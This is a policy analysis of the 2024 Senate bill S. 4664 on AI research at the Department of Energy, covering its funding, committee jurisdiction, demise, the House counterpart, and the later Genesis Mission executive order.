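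There was also a reasonable case for leaving the number out, because the introduced text fixed the sum before DOE had worked out what it needed. The strategic plan had to cover DOE's "resource needs", and section 8 required a five-year budget projection within 180 days. But this argument is stronger for the total than for the minimums. Whatever the total, the minimums could have protected funding for education and, with one more added to the bill, for the risk program.

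### Running a program without an authorized sum

Congress could legally have funded the program even with the $2.4 billion removed from the bill. A law that orders an agency to run a program is generally enough for Congress to appropriate money for it, even if the law states no amount. Congress also gives hundreds of billions of dollars a year to programs whose authorizations have expired.

Even when a bill authorizes an amount, Congress may appropriate less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $50 billion over five years for the Office of Science, an average of $10 billion a year, but the office has been getting around $8 billion. Supporters can still cite an authorized amount when they ask appropriators for money, but S. 4664 would no longer have given them one.

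If Congress had passed the reported text but appropriated no extra money, DOE could have started the work with its ordinary research budgets, as long as the work fitted the purposes Congress had set for them. The laboratories could have used their Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds, which let them choose some of their own research. Companies could have contributed equipment, as AMD later did for Lux. DOE could have cited its legal duty under the act to argue for more money the following year.

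Any money for AI from the ordinary budgets would have come out of other work. An Office of Science manager who moved $30 million to an AI center might have had to cancel chemistry experiments or run an X-ray source for fewer weeks. The law would have made AI a priority without specifying which work to cut.

DOE would probably have met some of the requirements by relabeling existing research groups. It could have called eight of them centers, appointed directors and asked each for a roadmap. This would have been harder under the introduced text, because each center needed $30 million a year. A missed deadline would have had few consequences, because officials cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and DOE could have cited the lack of funds.

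### What Congress gave DOE afterwards

Congress provided some money for AI at DOE in 2025 without passing S. 4664. Section 50404 of that year's budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, appropriated $150 million for AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025). IFP reports that the same law gave the NNSA $115 million. The law appropriated both sums directly, so DOE did not have to wait for the yearly spending bills.

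Together they come to $265 million, about 11% of what the introduced text would have authorized for a single year, but DOE could actually spend this money. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission more than four months after he signed the budget law, and it covers much more than these partnerships, so Hill Heat overstated the connection when it wrote that section 50404 authorized the mission.

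The administration's next request was much larger. In its fiscal year 2027 budget, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at DOE, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers, but it did not request money for Genesis by name. The $1.2 billion is half the yearly amount in the bill as introduced, and some of it would go to quantum technology.

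IFP found that the energy spending bill that came out of committee in the House left out the office's funding. Picon (2026), in *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*, reported on 22 June that the House was preparing to debate the bill, but it had still not reached the floor in early July.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year started. Its announcement gave no figure for the AI office or for DOE as a whole. The two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, so the $1.2 billion was only a request. DOE has been setting up the office anyway, which it can do by reorganizing existing staff.

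### New money and the $5 billion figure

By mid-2026 DOE had awarded $320 million for the Genesis Mission's shared technology platform and invited applications for another $294 million to work on its scientific challenges. IFP reports that most of this $614 million came from DOE's regular yearly budget, including the laboratories' discretionary research funds, and some from the 2025 budget law. That law provided only $265 million, so at least $349 million must have come from elsewhere.

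| Money | Amount | New or existing? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law | $150 million | New |
| NNSA's AI money in the same law | $115 million | New |
| Genesis awards and offers by mid-2026 | $614 million | Mostly existing budgets, plus part of the $265 million above |
| Office of AI and Quantum, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | New if Congress agrees |
| Federal commitments to Genesis, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | No public breakdown |

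Adding up later announcements can count the same money twice. The $159 million in Genesis awards from October 2026 is probably part of the $294 million that DOE had already offered. In *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, Graham (2026) reported another $96 million for early-career researchers, but DOE has given such grants since 2010, so that money may not be new either.

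Some of the work also predates the label. Hill Heat noted that two of the three Genesis projects Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced in 2025 were already under way. One applies AI to particle accelerators, and the other links robotic biology laboratories and already had support from two Office of Science programs. IFP found that DOE had drawn most of the mission's 26 challenges from existing research at the laboratories.

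The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July that several federal agencies were contributing, but the government has not published how much each would give, over how many years, or from which appropriations. DOE's $614 million is about 12% of the total, and the $265 million that Congress specifically appropriated for AI at DOE is about 5%.

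Other agencies may have new money, so the new share could be higher than 5%. But most of the $5 billion is probably money that the agencies already had or expected to get. The $12 billion in the introduced text was a limit on future appropriations for one department, while the $5 billion is a total of commitments by several, so comparing the two does not show that Genesis received nearly half of what FASST was supposed to get.

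Relabeling can still be useful. If the accelerator scientists at seven laboratories start sharing their data because they now belong to one program, they may get more out of the same budget. But relabeling doesn't fund extra researchers or computers, so DOE's total research budget is a better guide to whether the department has more to spend.

IFP argues that DOE should cut the 26 challenges to a handful with measurable goals, and that Congress should then provide more money. This seems like good advice, and it would have applied equally to S. 4664. As introduced, the bill would have authorized $12 billion for "best-in-class" models without defining the term or choosing any scientific problem for them to solve.

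## The Energy committee's jurisdiction and the bill's path through Congress

The Senate refers bills to committees by subject. Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* lists each committee's subjects, and AI is not among them. In 2024, a senator who wanted to legislate on AI could therefore influence where a bill went by choosing which agency would do the work and what that work would be. Manchin and Murkowski wrote a bill that fit the jurisdiction of the Energy committee, which Manchin chaired.

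### Which committee gets an AI bill?

| Senate committee | Some of its subjects under Rule XXV | What they could cover in an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Natural Resources | "Energy policy"; "energy research and development"; "nonmilitary development of nuclear energy" | AI research at DOE's civilian laboratories |
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | "Science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy"; "standards and measurement"; "interstate commerce" | Rules for AI companies, and model testing by the Commerce Department |
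| Armed Services | "National security aspects of nuclear energy"; "military research and development" | The NNSA and the weapons laboratories |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | "Economic stabilization and defense production" | Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, like those in Biden's order |

These subjects overlap. Training an AI model on data from a fusion experiment is energy research, but it is also science and technology research, which belongs to Commerce. Five committees share nuclear energy, including Environment and Public Works, Foreign Relations, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. When a bill covers several committees' subjects, the Senate normally sends the whole bill to the committee whose subject predominates. In practice, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, makes that decision.

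The Energy committee treats the national laboratories as part of its jurisdiction, although Rule XXV does not mention them. LegiStorm's *Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee Energy Subcommittee* reproduces the subcommittee's description of its work, which includes "DOE National Laboratories" and research on new technologies.

Almost every duty in S. 4664 fell on the secretary of energy. Section 8 would also have amended the Department of Energy Organization Act, the 1977 law that created the department, a change clearly within the Energy committee's jurisdiction. The amendment would have added the Office of Critical and Emerging Technology to look for gaps in American technology, help DOE respond to "technological surprise" and advise on the risks of new technologies. The secretary would have appointed the office's director without Senate approval.

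### Permits, the grid and data centers

Three other sections strengthened the committee's claim to jurisdiction. Under sections 5 and 6, AI would have been used to help build the energy system, and section 7 dealt with the electricity that AI consumes.

Section 5 would have given the secretary 180 days to start using AI to improve federal permitting for energy projects, including projects for critical materials such as lithium. Before a federal agency approves a large project, the National Environmental Policy Act usually requires it to study the environmental effects, which can take years. DOE would have built software to find information about the same area in past studies and check it against a new application. It would also have built language models that turn maps and tables into a rough draft for government reviewers.

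The most consequential part of section 5 was probably a search of past decisions to support "more flexible and effective categorical exclusions". A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the detailed environmental study for a type of project that normally does little harm. If thousands of old reviews of geothermal test wells nearly all predicted no serious damage, AI could find that pattern and DOE could use it to argue for an exclusion. However, the reviews mostly record what agencies expected before drilling, so the search might miss wells that later caused damage.

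The committee's version, in the U.S. Senate print, added a requirement to share the code, training data and supporting documents with other agencies. This was an improvement because agencies such as the Interior Department issue many of the permits that energy projects need.

The committee also dropped a comma, so that "using artificial intelligence" seemed to describe the critical materials projects instead of DOE's method, though the rest of the section makes the meaning clear enough. In *Senate bill would boost DOE's work on artificial intelligence*, Norman (2024) had already made a similar mistake about the introduced text, describing it as a way to streamline permitting "for AI projects".

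Section 6 was about the wait to connect new power plants to the grid. Before a plant can connect, the company that runs the transmission lines has to study whether the plant would overload them. Manchin told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in September 2024 that 2.6 million megawatts of proposed generation were waiting to connect and that the average wait was five years. The proposed generation was about twice the capacity of all power plants then operating in the country.

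Both texts gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator within DOE, 18 months to begin writing a new rule but set no deadline for finishing it. The rule would have required transmission companies to share and use, "as appropriate", the best ways of managing the queue with AI and other computing tools. Better software can speed up the studies, especially when one project drops out and changes the results for the projects behind it. But many projects also need new transmission lines, so the effect on the five-year wait would probably have been modest.

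Section 7 gave the secretary a year to report to Congress on the growth of data centers and their demand for power. The report had to recommend ways for DOE to help the centers get electricity, use less of it and stay in the United States. Some of this would have repeated existing work. In December 2024, under an earlier law, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

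The committee added a more unusual subject, the risk that somebody might manipulate data centers "through nefarious means" to disrupt the power supply. An accident on the evening of 10 July 2024, the day Manchin and Murkowski introduced the bill, had shown how this could work. A fault on a power line led about 60 data centers in Virginia to switch to backup power at almost the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to keep it stable. An attacker who could trigger the same response repeatedly, or in several places, could do more damage.

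### What the sponsors gained and gave up

Referral to the Energy committee gave the sponsors control over the bill's early progress. Manchin could schedule a hearing and put the bill on an agenda himself, and Murkowski was a former chair. Had the bill gone to the Commerce committee, its progress would have depended on that committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, who was promoting her own AI bill. Her Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Commerce committee approved on 31 July 2024, would have given the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute a legal basis.

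To keep the bill in the Energy committee, the sponsors could impose few requirements on AI companies. A section forcing companies to submit their models for testing would have strengthened the Commerce committee's claim to the whole bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would put such a program in DOE, but it still went to the Commerce committee. Only section 6 of S. 4664 would have led to binding rules for private businesses outside the laboratories, and those rules would have applied to transmission companies.

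Manchin presented the bill as a research program from the start, and there is no public sign that he or Murkowski wanted to regulate AI companies and gave up the idea to keep the bill in their committee. The committee's jurisdiction would have made a section regulating them hard to add, but the sponsors may never have considered one.

The bill's reliance on the NNSA was a more practical problem. The sponsors counted the NNSA's classified computers and weapons data among DOE's main advantages, but the Armed Services Committee oversees them. That committee writes the annual defense authorization act, which sets many of the NNSA's duties and funding limits, so it could have restricted the NNSA's part in FASST the following year without consulting the Energy committee.

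DOE's structure added to the difficulty. By law, NNSA staff take orders from the secretary of energy and their own administrator, but not from other DOE officials. Section 8 placed the new technology office under the under secretary for science and innovation, so its director could have asked the weapons laboratories to share a computer but could not have ordered them to. This weakness in the design was not fatal, because disputes would have gone to the secretary, and a secretary who cared about FASST could have settled them.

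### From the first hearing to the committee vote

The Energy committee held a hearing on DOE's role in AI in September 2023, before FASST was named. David Turk and Rick Stevens were among the witnesses. Manchin and Murkowski introduced S. 4664 in July 2024, and the committee discussed it on 12 September 2024 together with bills on quantum computing and energy cybersecurity.

Manchin's case at the second hearing was mostly about China. He showed a chart in which China had 37% of high-quality research papers on AI and the United States had 13%. He told the committee this meant China had "37 percent more capabilities", which the chart did not show. American companies had the strongest AI models at the time, so papers were a poor guide to which country was ahead.

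He also submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five make or design computer hardware, which DOE would have needed to buy in large quantities under the bill. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE research funding, sent a statement of support. These endorsements show that likely suppliers and recipients of the money liked the bill, but they are weaker evidence that it was a good way to develop AI.

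The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Business Meeting Agenda* (2024), dated 26 September, listed S. 4664 as item 59 of 79. The bill was still item 59 when the committee met to vote on 19 November. This was Manchin's last business meeting as chairman, as he was retiring from the Senate. The committee called the 75 measures it approved that day a record.

The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee voted individually on five measures, which concerned rivers and a coal mine in Montana, land in Nevada (two bills), and the site of a football stadium in Washington. The committee's disagreements were clearly about public land. It approved S. 4664 by voice vote along with 69 other measures, so nobody had to defend the bill.

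The voice vote also adopted the sponsors' replacement text, known in Congress as an amendment in the nature of a substitute. Committees like this method because they can settle many small changes in advance instead of voting on each one, but it also makes large changes easy to miss. Here, the new version omitted $12 billion and added a section about foreign visitors.

### The section on foreign visitors

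Section 9 was already in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, which Manchin and Murkowski proposed, so other members did not force it on them at the meeting. The section did not mention AI and concerned foreign scientists in any field who wanted access to any national laboratory's buildings, information or technology. According to its findings, the laboratories gave such access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

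The bill would have required DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence to have a policy for judging the risk of visits such as a Chinese physicist's six-month stay at Argonne. If the office's director had reason to think that the physicist might gather information for a foreign government, the office would have had to warn Argonne, describe the risk and, when appropriate, suggest precautions such as keeping her away from certain equipment. Argonne could still have admitted her without those precautions, but DOE would have had to count the case in a quarterly report to Congress on how often laboratories acted against the office's advice.

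This was much milder than a ban. A laboratory director who ignored several warnings would probably have had to explain this to Congress, which might have been enough to make laboratories cautious. But the section left a large gap by excluding employees of DOE and of the contractors that run the laboratories, even though much of the alarm about Chinese spying concerned people who had worked there.

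John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, had raised that concern at the September hearing. He cited a 2022 report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies, which he said found that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. He told the committee that researchers who returned to China then helped its military programs. He thought that most of the Chinese scientists still at the laboratories were acting in good faith, but that Beijing could threaten their families.

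Manchin told the same hearing that he and Barrasso had spent months working with members of the Intelligence Committee on security at the laboratories. He was confident that they could get a measure into that year's defense authorization act. Section 9 very likely came from those talks. Its findings begin "The Senate finds", while the findings at the start of the bill begin "Congress finds", which suggests that the drafters took the section from another document.

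The defense act that became law that December was stricter about the weapons sites. It barred citizens of several countries, including China and Russia, from the sites' non-public areas unless the secretary of energy granted a waiver.

### How the bill died

Manchin reported the bill to the full Senate on 21 November, and it became No. 631 on the Senate's legislative calendar, which lists bills ready for debate in the order they arrived. A place on the calendar does not guarantee a vote. If a single senator had objected, the majority leader would have had to spend days of floor time on S. 4664 and find 60 votes to end debate.

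Manchin had other priorities for the six weeks that remained. Brugger (2024) wrote in *Senate committee approves permitting, grid package* that his separate energy permitting bill, which the committee had approved 15 to 4 in July, could become the capstone of his career in Congress. The day after the November meeting, *Senators look to pass offshore energy, wildfire bills* (Streater, 2024) reported that the committee's leaders were looking for a way to get dozens of bills into law by the end of the year. Manchin expected many of them to be combined in a public lands package, where a bill about AI would have been out of place.

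In December, Congress passed the stadium bill from the same meeting as S. 4664, so a lack of time does not fully explain why S. 4664 never got a vote. The permitting bill did not pass.

The other obvious route was the annual defense authorization act, to which members attach many unrelated bills. The version that became law in December 2024 did not establish FASST, so any attempt to add the text of S. 4664 failed. The official history of S. 4664 would not show whether anyone had filed its text as an amendment to the defense bill.

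S. 4664 expired with all other unfinished bills on 3 January 2025, the day Manchin left the Senate. Senators can introduce the same text again after a bill expires. For example, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, also expired that day, but its supporters reintroduced it within weeks and it became law in May 2025.

FYI lists Murkowski as the only cosponsor of S. 4664, so after Manchin, its sponsor, retired, she was the only remaining senator whose name was on it. She does not appear to have reintroduced it. After Republicans won the Senate majority in November 2024, Mike Lee of Utah became the committee's chairman. Bill numbers restart with each Congress, so any S. 4664 from 2025 or 2026 is a different bill.

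Some websites still present the 2024 bill as active. In an update dated March 2026, *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation* (Werner, 2024) incorrectly states that the bill "continues to move through the legislative process". The update also describes the 10% minimum for workforce training as part of the bill, although the committee removed it in 2024. Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress, describes the bill as sitting in committee with no vote scheduled, but the committee finished with it in November 2024 and Congress can no longer vote on it. AGORA correctly marks it as defunct.

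### The smaller House bill

The House version was H.R. 9671, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, introduced it on 18 September 2024 with Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat.

| | S. 4664 | H.R. 9671 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Senate Energy and Natural Resources | House Science, Space, and Technology |
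| Money for the AI program | $2.4 billion a year for five years as introduced; no sum as reported | $300 million a year for six years |
| Research centers | At least eight, all inside national laboratories | At least two institutes |
| New researchers | At least 500 | Hiring optional, no number |
| AI risks | A program to evaluate and reduce them, with a list of at least seven (nine as reported) | A taxonomy, with no listed risks |
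| Energy permitting | A program to build AI tools | Research on whether AI could help |
| Grid connection rule | Yes | No |
| Data centers | Report to Congress | Report to Congress and at least one testbed |

Williams and Bonamici proposed to rewrite the section of the 2021 defense act that already required DOE to do AI research. This would have avoided creating a second, overlapping program in law. They wrote "advanced artificial intelligence systems" instead of "foundation model" or "frontier AI". The term was vaguer, but it did not require DOE's models to be dangerous or to have a certain number of parameters. They copied one mistake from the Senate bill, the instruction to distribute "sponsored research activities".

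Jurisdiction influenced this bill too. The House Science Committee oversees DOE's civilian research and nonmilitary laboratories, and the seven DOE offices that H.R. 9671 required to work together did not include the NNSA. The bill still covered classified computing and national security uses, so the division between civilian and military work was not strict. A rule for FERC would have brought in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as well.

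The bill went through committee much faster than its Senate counterpart. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) shows that the House Science Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 25 September, a week after the bill was introduced. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*, members accepted changes from Williams and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat. The bill expired with S. 4664 without a vote in the full House.

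Before either bill could become law, the House and Senate would have had to agree on a single text. The House sponsors wanted $1.8 billion over six years, while the Senate committee had removed the dollar figure from its bill. Only the Senate version had a risk program. A compromise would probably have looked more like the House bill, because it was cheaper and asked less of DOE. But both lead sponsors left Congress in January 2025. Williams, who had lost his seat in the November election, became head of the NNSA that September.

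### Testing goes to CAISI

By 2026 the main House bills on testing AI gave the work to CAISI in the Commerce Department. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

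Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment so that members could agree on an amount later. Even $100 million would be less than a twentieth of what S. 4664 originally authorized for DOE each year. This comparison favors DOE, because most of its money would have gone to computers and research, while CAISI mainly evaluates models and writes guidance.

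Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also published a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). It would give CAISI a legal basis, provide for licensed outside auditors for AI developers, and limit state AI laws. Among other tasks, the center would examine safeguards against people using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy-security threats, almost the same list that S. 4664 had given DOE. The commerce secretary would consult the energy secretary when setting up the center, whereas the 2024 bill would have had the energy secretary consult the commerce secretary about AI risks.

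In the Senate, the choice between DOE and Commerce could partly reflect which committee wrote the bill. That explanation works less well in the House, where the Science Committee oversees both DOE's civilian research and the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, so its members could have put the testing program in either department. They chose Commerce, which already had agreements with AI companies. That seems reasonable for most risks, although Commerce would still need DOE's help to judge an AI model's answer about nuclear weapons.

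After the June vote, Obernolte's bill still had to pass the full House and then the Senate, where it would normally go to the Commerce Committee. Speaker Johnson was reluctant to take up AI before the November elections, which left both chambers only the last weeks of the Congress to pass it.

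## What a statute would have secured: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

S. 4664 expired 17 days before President Trump took office, so no law authorized FASST when the new administration began. The initiative ended before the year was over, though DOE seems never to have announced this. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on DOE's programs, recorded only that the Genesis Mission had replaced it. According to IFP, FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", so there was little to shut down.

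The order that launched Genesis ten months into the new administration does not mention FASST, but it directs DOE to do many of the same things. The new officials were free to keep or drop any part of the plan, so the handover is a useful test of how much codification matters. The test is limited, however, because Trump's officials wanted more AI at DOE, and the outcome is weak evidence of what would have happened under a president who wanted less.

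### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technology

In 2019 DOE set up an office to coordinate its AI work, and in 2023 it replaced that office with the Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, according to Future of Life Institute's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technology (OCET)*. No law required DOE to have the new office, which Latitude Media's *The Department of Energy is reorganizing* describes as bringing together research from the 17 laboratories to inform policy.

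Section 8 of S. 4664 would have required the office to look for gaps in American technology, prepare for surprises, and get the laboratories more involved in national science policy and international forums. The office would also have advised on the risks of new technologies, including "inadvertent or deliberate misuses". Its director would have had to be "specially qualified" by background and experience. Both texts required the office to work closely with the NNSA and the Office of Science, and the version in the U.S. Congress print added DOE's applied energy offices.

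The secretary would have had 180 days to send Congress an action plan. The plan would have reviewed DOE's existing investments in these technologies, described any shortcomings that might harm the country's competitiveness or security, and projected five years of spending. Every two years after that, the secretary would have had to send Congress a new plan and a report on progress towards the previous plan's goals. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2025, Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, would have had to deliver the first plan by 30 June.

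Instead, DOE reorganized on 20 November 2025. The department's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) listed the office under a new name, the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) and McKenzie's *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (2025) also reported the change. DOE also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to lead its work on AI and supercomputers.

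FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that this second office might have taken over some of the old one's functions. DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions, so it was unclear who would handle biotechnology and semiconductors, which the old office had also covered. Probably one office got the name and some of the staff, and the other got the AI work. Looking for gaps in American technology fits an office that writes roadmaps, but advising on misuse does not obviously fit either office.

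The Department of Energy Organization Act lets the secretary create, merge and close offices, but not abolish an office that the act itself established or transfer the functions that the act gives it. Section 8 would have put the technology office into that act, so Wright would have needed Congress to abolish it.

However, the same reorganization shows how much a secretary can change even offices that Congress has written into law. Congress gave the Office of Technology Transitions a legal basis in 2020, and DOE renamed it and moved it under a different official. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law, disappeared from the new organization chart, and DOE's briefing showed its work divided among five other offices. Both offices rest on laws other than the 1977 act, so the technology office proposed in the bill would have had somewhat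 better protection.

Section 8 would probably have preserved a small office with the name the bill gave it, but Wright could still have built a larger, separate AI office.

### The platform, the challenges and the projects

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, four days after the reorganization. McKenzie (2025) reported that DOE wanted American research and engineering to become twice as productive, and to have twice the impact, within ten years. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), does not include this goal or any way to measure scientific productivity.

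The Genesis Mission's main project is the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect DOE's supercomputers, commercial clouds, datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. On the finished platform, a chemist at Argonne who wants a better battery electrolyte could start with a model trained on DOE's chemistry data. An AI agent would use the model to pick promising mixtures and simulate them on a supercomputer. A robotic laboratory would then make and test the best few, and the results would go back into the training data.

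Several national laboratories already had robotic materials science labs, and IFP notes that startups have raised large sums to build their own. The order mostly adds connections between these labs, along with a schedule.

| Due date | Task for the secretary of energy |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
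| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the first annual report to the president |

The August deadline is loose because DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, subject to available money. S. 4664 gave DOE much longer for its hardest task, allowing three years for foundation models, but it did not require DOE to test anything in the meantime.

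DOE settled on 26 challenges. In IFP's grouping, eight concern basic science, seven concern cutting costs, six concern national security and three concern manufacturing. The other two deal with data centers and with digitizing old nuclear records. Some have numerical targets. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, is to deliver reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50%.

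Several challenges overlap with parts of S. 4664 outside the FASST program. The grid challenge aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and includes connecting new power plants, the subject of section 6. The buildings challenge includes faster permitting, though section 5 was about permitting for energy projects. Genesis also has a research challenge on data centers, the subject of a report called for in section 7.

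The energy priorities have also changed. FASST's backers promised new sources of clean energy. The Genesis list has challenges for nuclear power, fusion, and underground resources such as oil, gas and geothermal heat, but none specifically for wind or solar power. S. 4664 would not have prevented this, since neither text required work on either.

In February 2026 DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium for companies, universities and laboratories. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International, runs it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) listed working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. Members can use the consortium to find partners and apply for funding together.

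By June, researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and head of Genesis, called this a record for DOE. In July the department chose nearly 300 from applications that covered all 50 states, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). After another round in October, it put the first-year total at 297 projects, so at most about one proposal in 17 succeeded.

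With nearly 300 projects, DOE can test many more ideas than it could have through the bill's eight or more centers, and it can drop the projects that fail. A center is better suited to work that needs the same large team for years, such as building and maintaining a foundation model.

### The bill and the order compared

The committee's changes make little difference to this comparison, except that the introduced text listed seven AI risks.

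| | S. 4664, reported text | Executive Order 14363 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Assemble training data from DOE and open science; plan for using classified data | Choose first datasets; plan for adding data from agencies, universities and companies |
| Computing | Build and buy classified and unclassified AI computers | Connect DOE's computers and secure clouds; identify further partnerships or improvements |
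| Models | "Best-in-class" foundation models within three years | Foundation models for particular scientific fields, and AI agents; no deadline for finishing them |
| Centers | At least eight, all in national laboratories | None; at least 20 challenges |
| Risk evaluation | A program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, with nine listed | No such program; security rules for the platform |
| Reports | Yearly to Congress, including findings and spending | Yearly to the president, with no requirement to cover spending |
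| Workforce | At least 500 new researchers | Fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with no number |

In some respects the order is better drafted than the bill. It calls for "domain-specific" models and sets no minimum size, so a small model that predicts protein structures would count. It also avoids the bill's accidental requirement that DOE's foundation models be good at dangerous tasks. And it requires DOE to set policies on who owns and can license the results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments, a question S. 4664 left open.

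The order also puts the president's science adviser in charge of the mission across the government and requires other participating agencies to use the platform for work on the challenges. S. 4664 would have directed the energy secretary to form partnerships with other agencies, but it could not have made them take part.

The workforce provisions of the bill and the order differ in content as well as size. Both versions of the bill told DOE to put "particular emphasis" on people from underrepresented groups when it hired and trained researchers. The order has no such instruction. In October 2026 DOE started a graduate fellowship that combines AI with scientific training (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026). The fellowship places students at national laboratories and with companies, much as the bill's training provisions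 might have done.

### What replaced the AI risk program

The order contains no replacement for the AI risk program. It does not require DOE to draw up a taxonomy of AI risks, test models for dangerous abilities or study alignment. FASST had a pillar for trustworthy models, but the words "safety" and "trustworthy" do not appear in the order.

It has several security provisions. DOE must follow the rules on classified information, protect its supply chain and meet federal cybersecurity standards. Outside partners must comply with privacy and export-control law, and DOE must vet anyone who wants to use the platform. These are real safeguards, and vetting in particular would make it harder for a would-be poisoner to get help from a DOE model. Of the nine risks in the reported bill, the provisions directly address data theft and partly address the exposure of classified information.

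But they cover who can get in and what can leak out. An evaluator would also want to know what a model can do in the hands of an approved user, or what an AI agent might do that its user did not intend. That matters more here than for an ordinary chatbot, because the platform is meant to connect AI agents to laboratories that can make things. The order names biotechnology as a priority, and one of the October projects will develop tools for designing enzymes. Nearly all such work is harmless, but a system that designs useful proteins may need to be tested to see whether it can also design harmful ones.

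LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, saw the order as an opportunity to modernize oversight of research with both beneficial and harmful uses. The energy secretary could still do this by using the department's existing powers to require tests for dangerous abilities before a model joins the platform. Commerce's testing center and the review process under Executive Order 14409 are not substitutes for such tests, because they deal mainly with companies' models.

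S. 4664 would have required a program of this kind without guaranteeing its quality. A secretary with no interest in the subject could have done little more than copy the bill's nine risks into a document and give one laboratory a small grant. But the annual report would have had to describe the program's findings, and a senator could then have asked why there were so few.

### Two ways to codify Genesis

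Eight days after Trump signed Executive Order 14363, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 6360, the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its one operative sentence would give the order "the force and effect of law", notwithstanding any other law or executive order. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence*, Kennedy said the bill would empower the laboratories to combine AI, data and researchers. They were already doing so under the order, so the bill would mainly stop a later president from canceling it.

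S. 4664 used the more common method, in which Congress writes out each duty, whereas the GENESIS Act would adopt the existing executive order. The president can now amend or revoke that order alone. If the GENESIS Act passed, even a small correction to the order's text would probably need another act of Congress, because a law that adopts a document normally adopts it as it stood at the time. Every deadline in the order's first-year schedule has passed, so Congress would be enacting expired deadlines if it approved the GENESIS Act this month.

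Some of the order's wording would also be odd in a statute. It directs DOE to update the challenges in line with "my Administration's" research priorities, and after 2029 a court might have to decide whose administration that meant. It gives duties to a special adviser on AI and crypto, a White House post that no law requires. And it repeatedly directs officials to act consistently with applicable law, which is hard to reconcile with a bill that overrides other laws.

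Detailed statutes also go out of date. The findings in S. 4664 cite Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked. The reported text names three energy offices that one of the centers could serve, and DOE renamed two of them in 2025. However, Congress can amend a detailed law one paragraph at a time. S. 4664 would also have given the secretary broad discretion. The name FASST appears only in a heading, and the operative text requires only "a centralized AI program", so Wright could probably have called that program the Genesis Mission without breaking the law.

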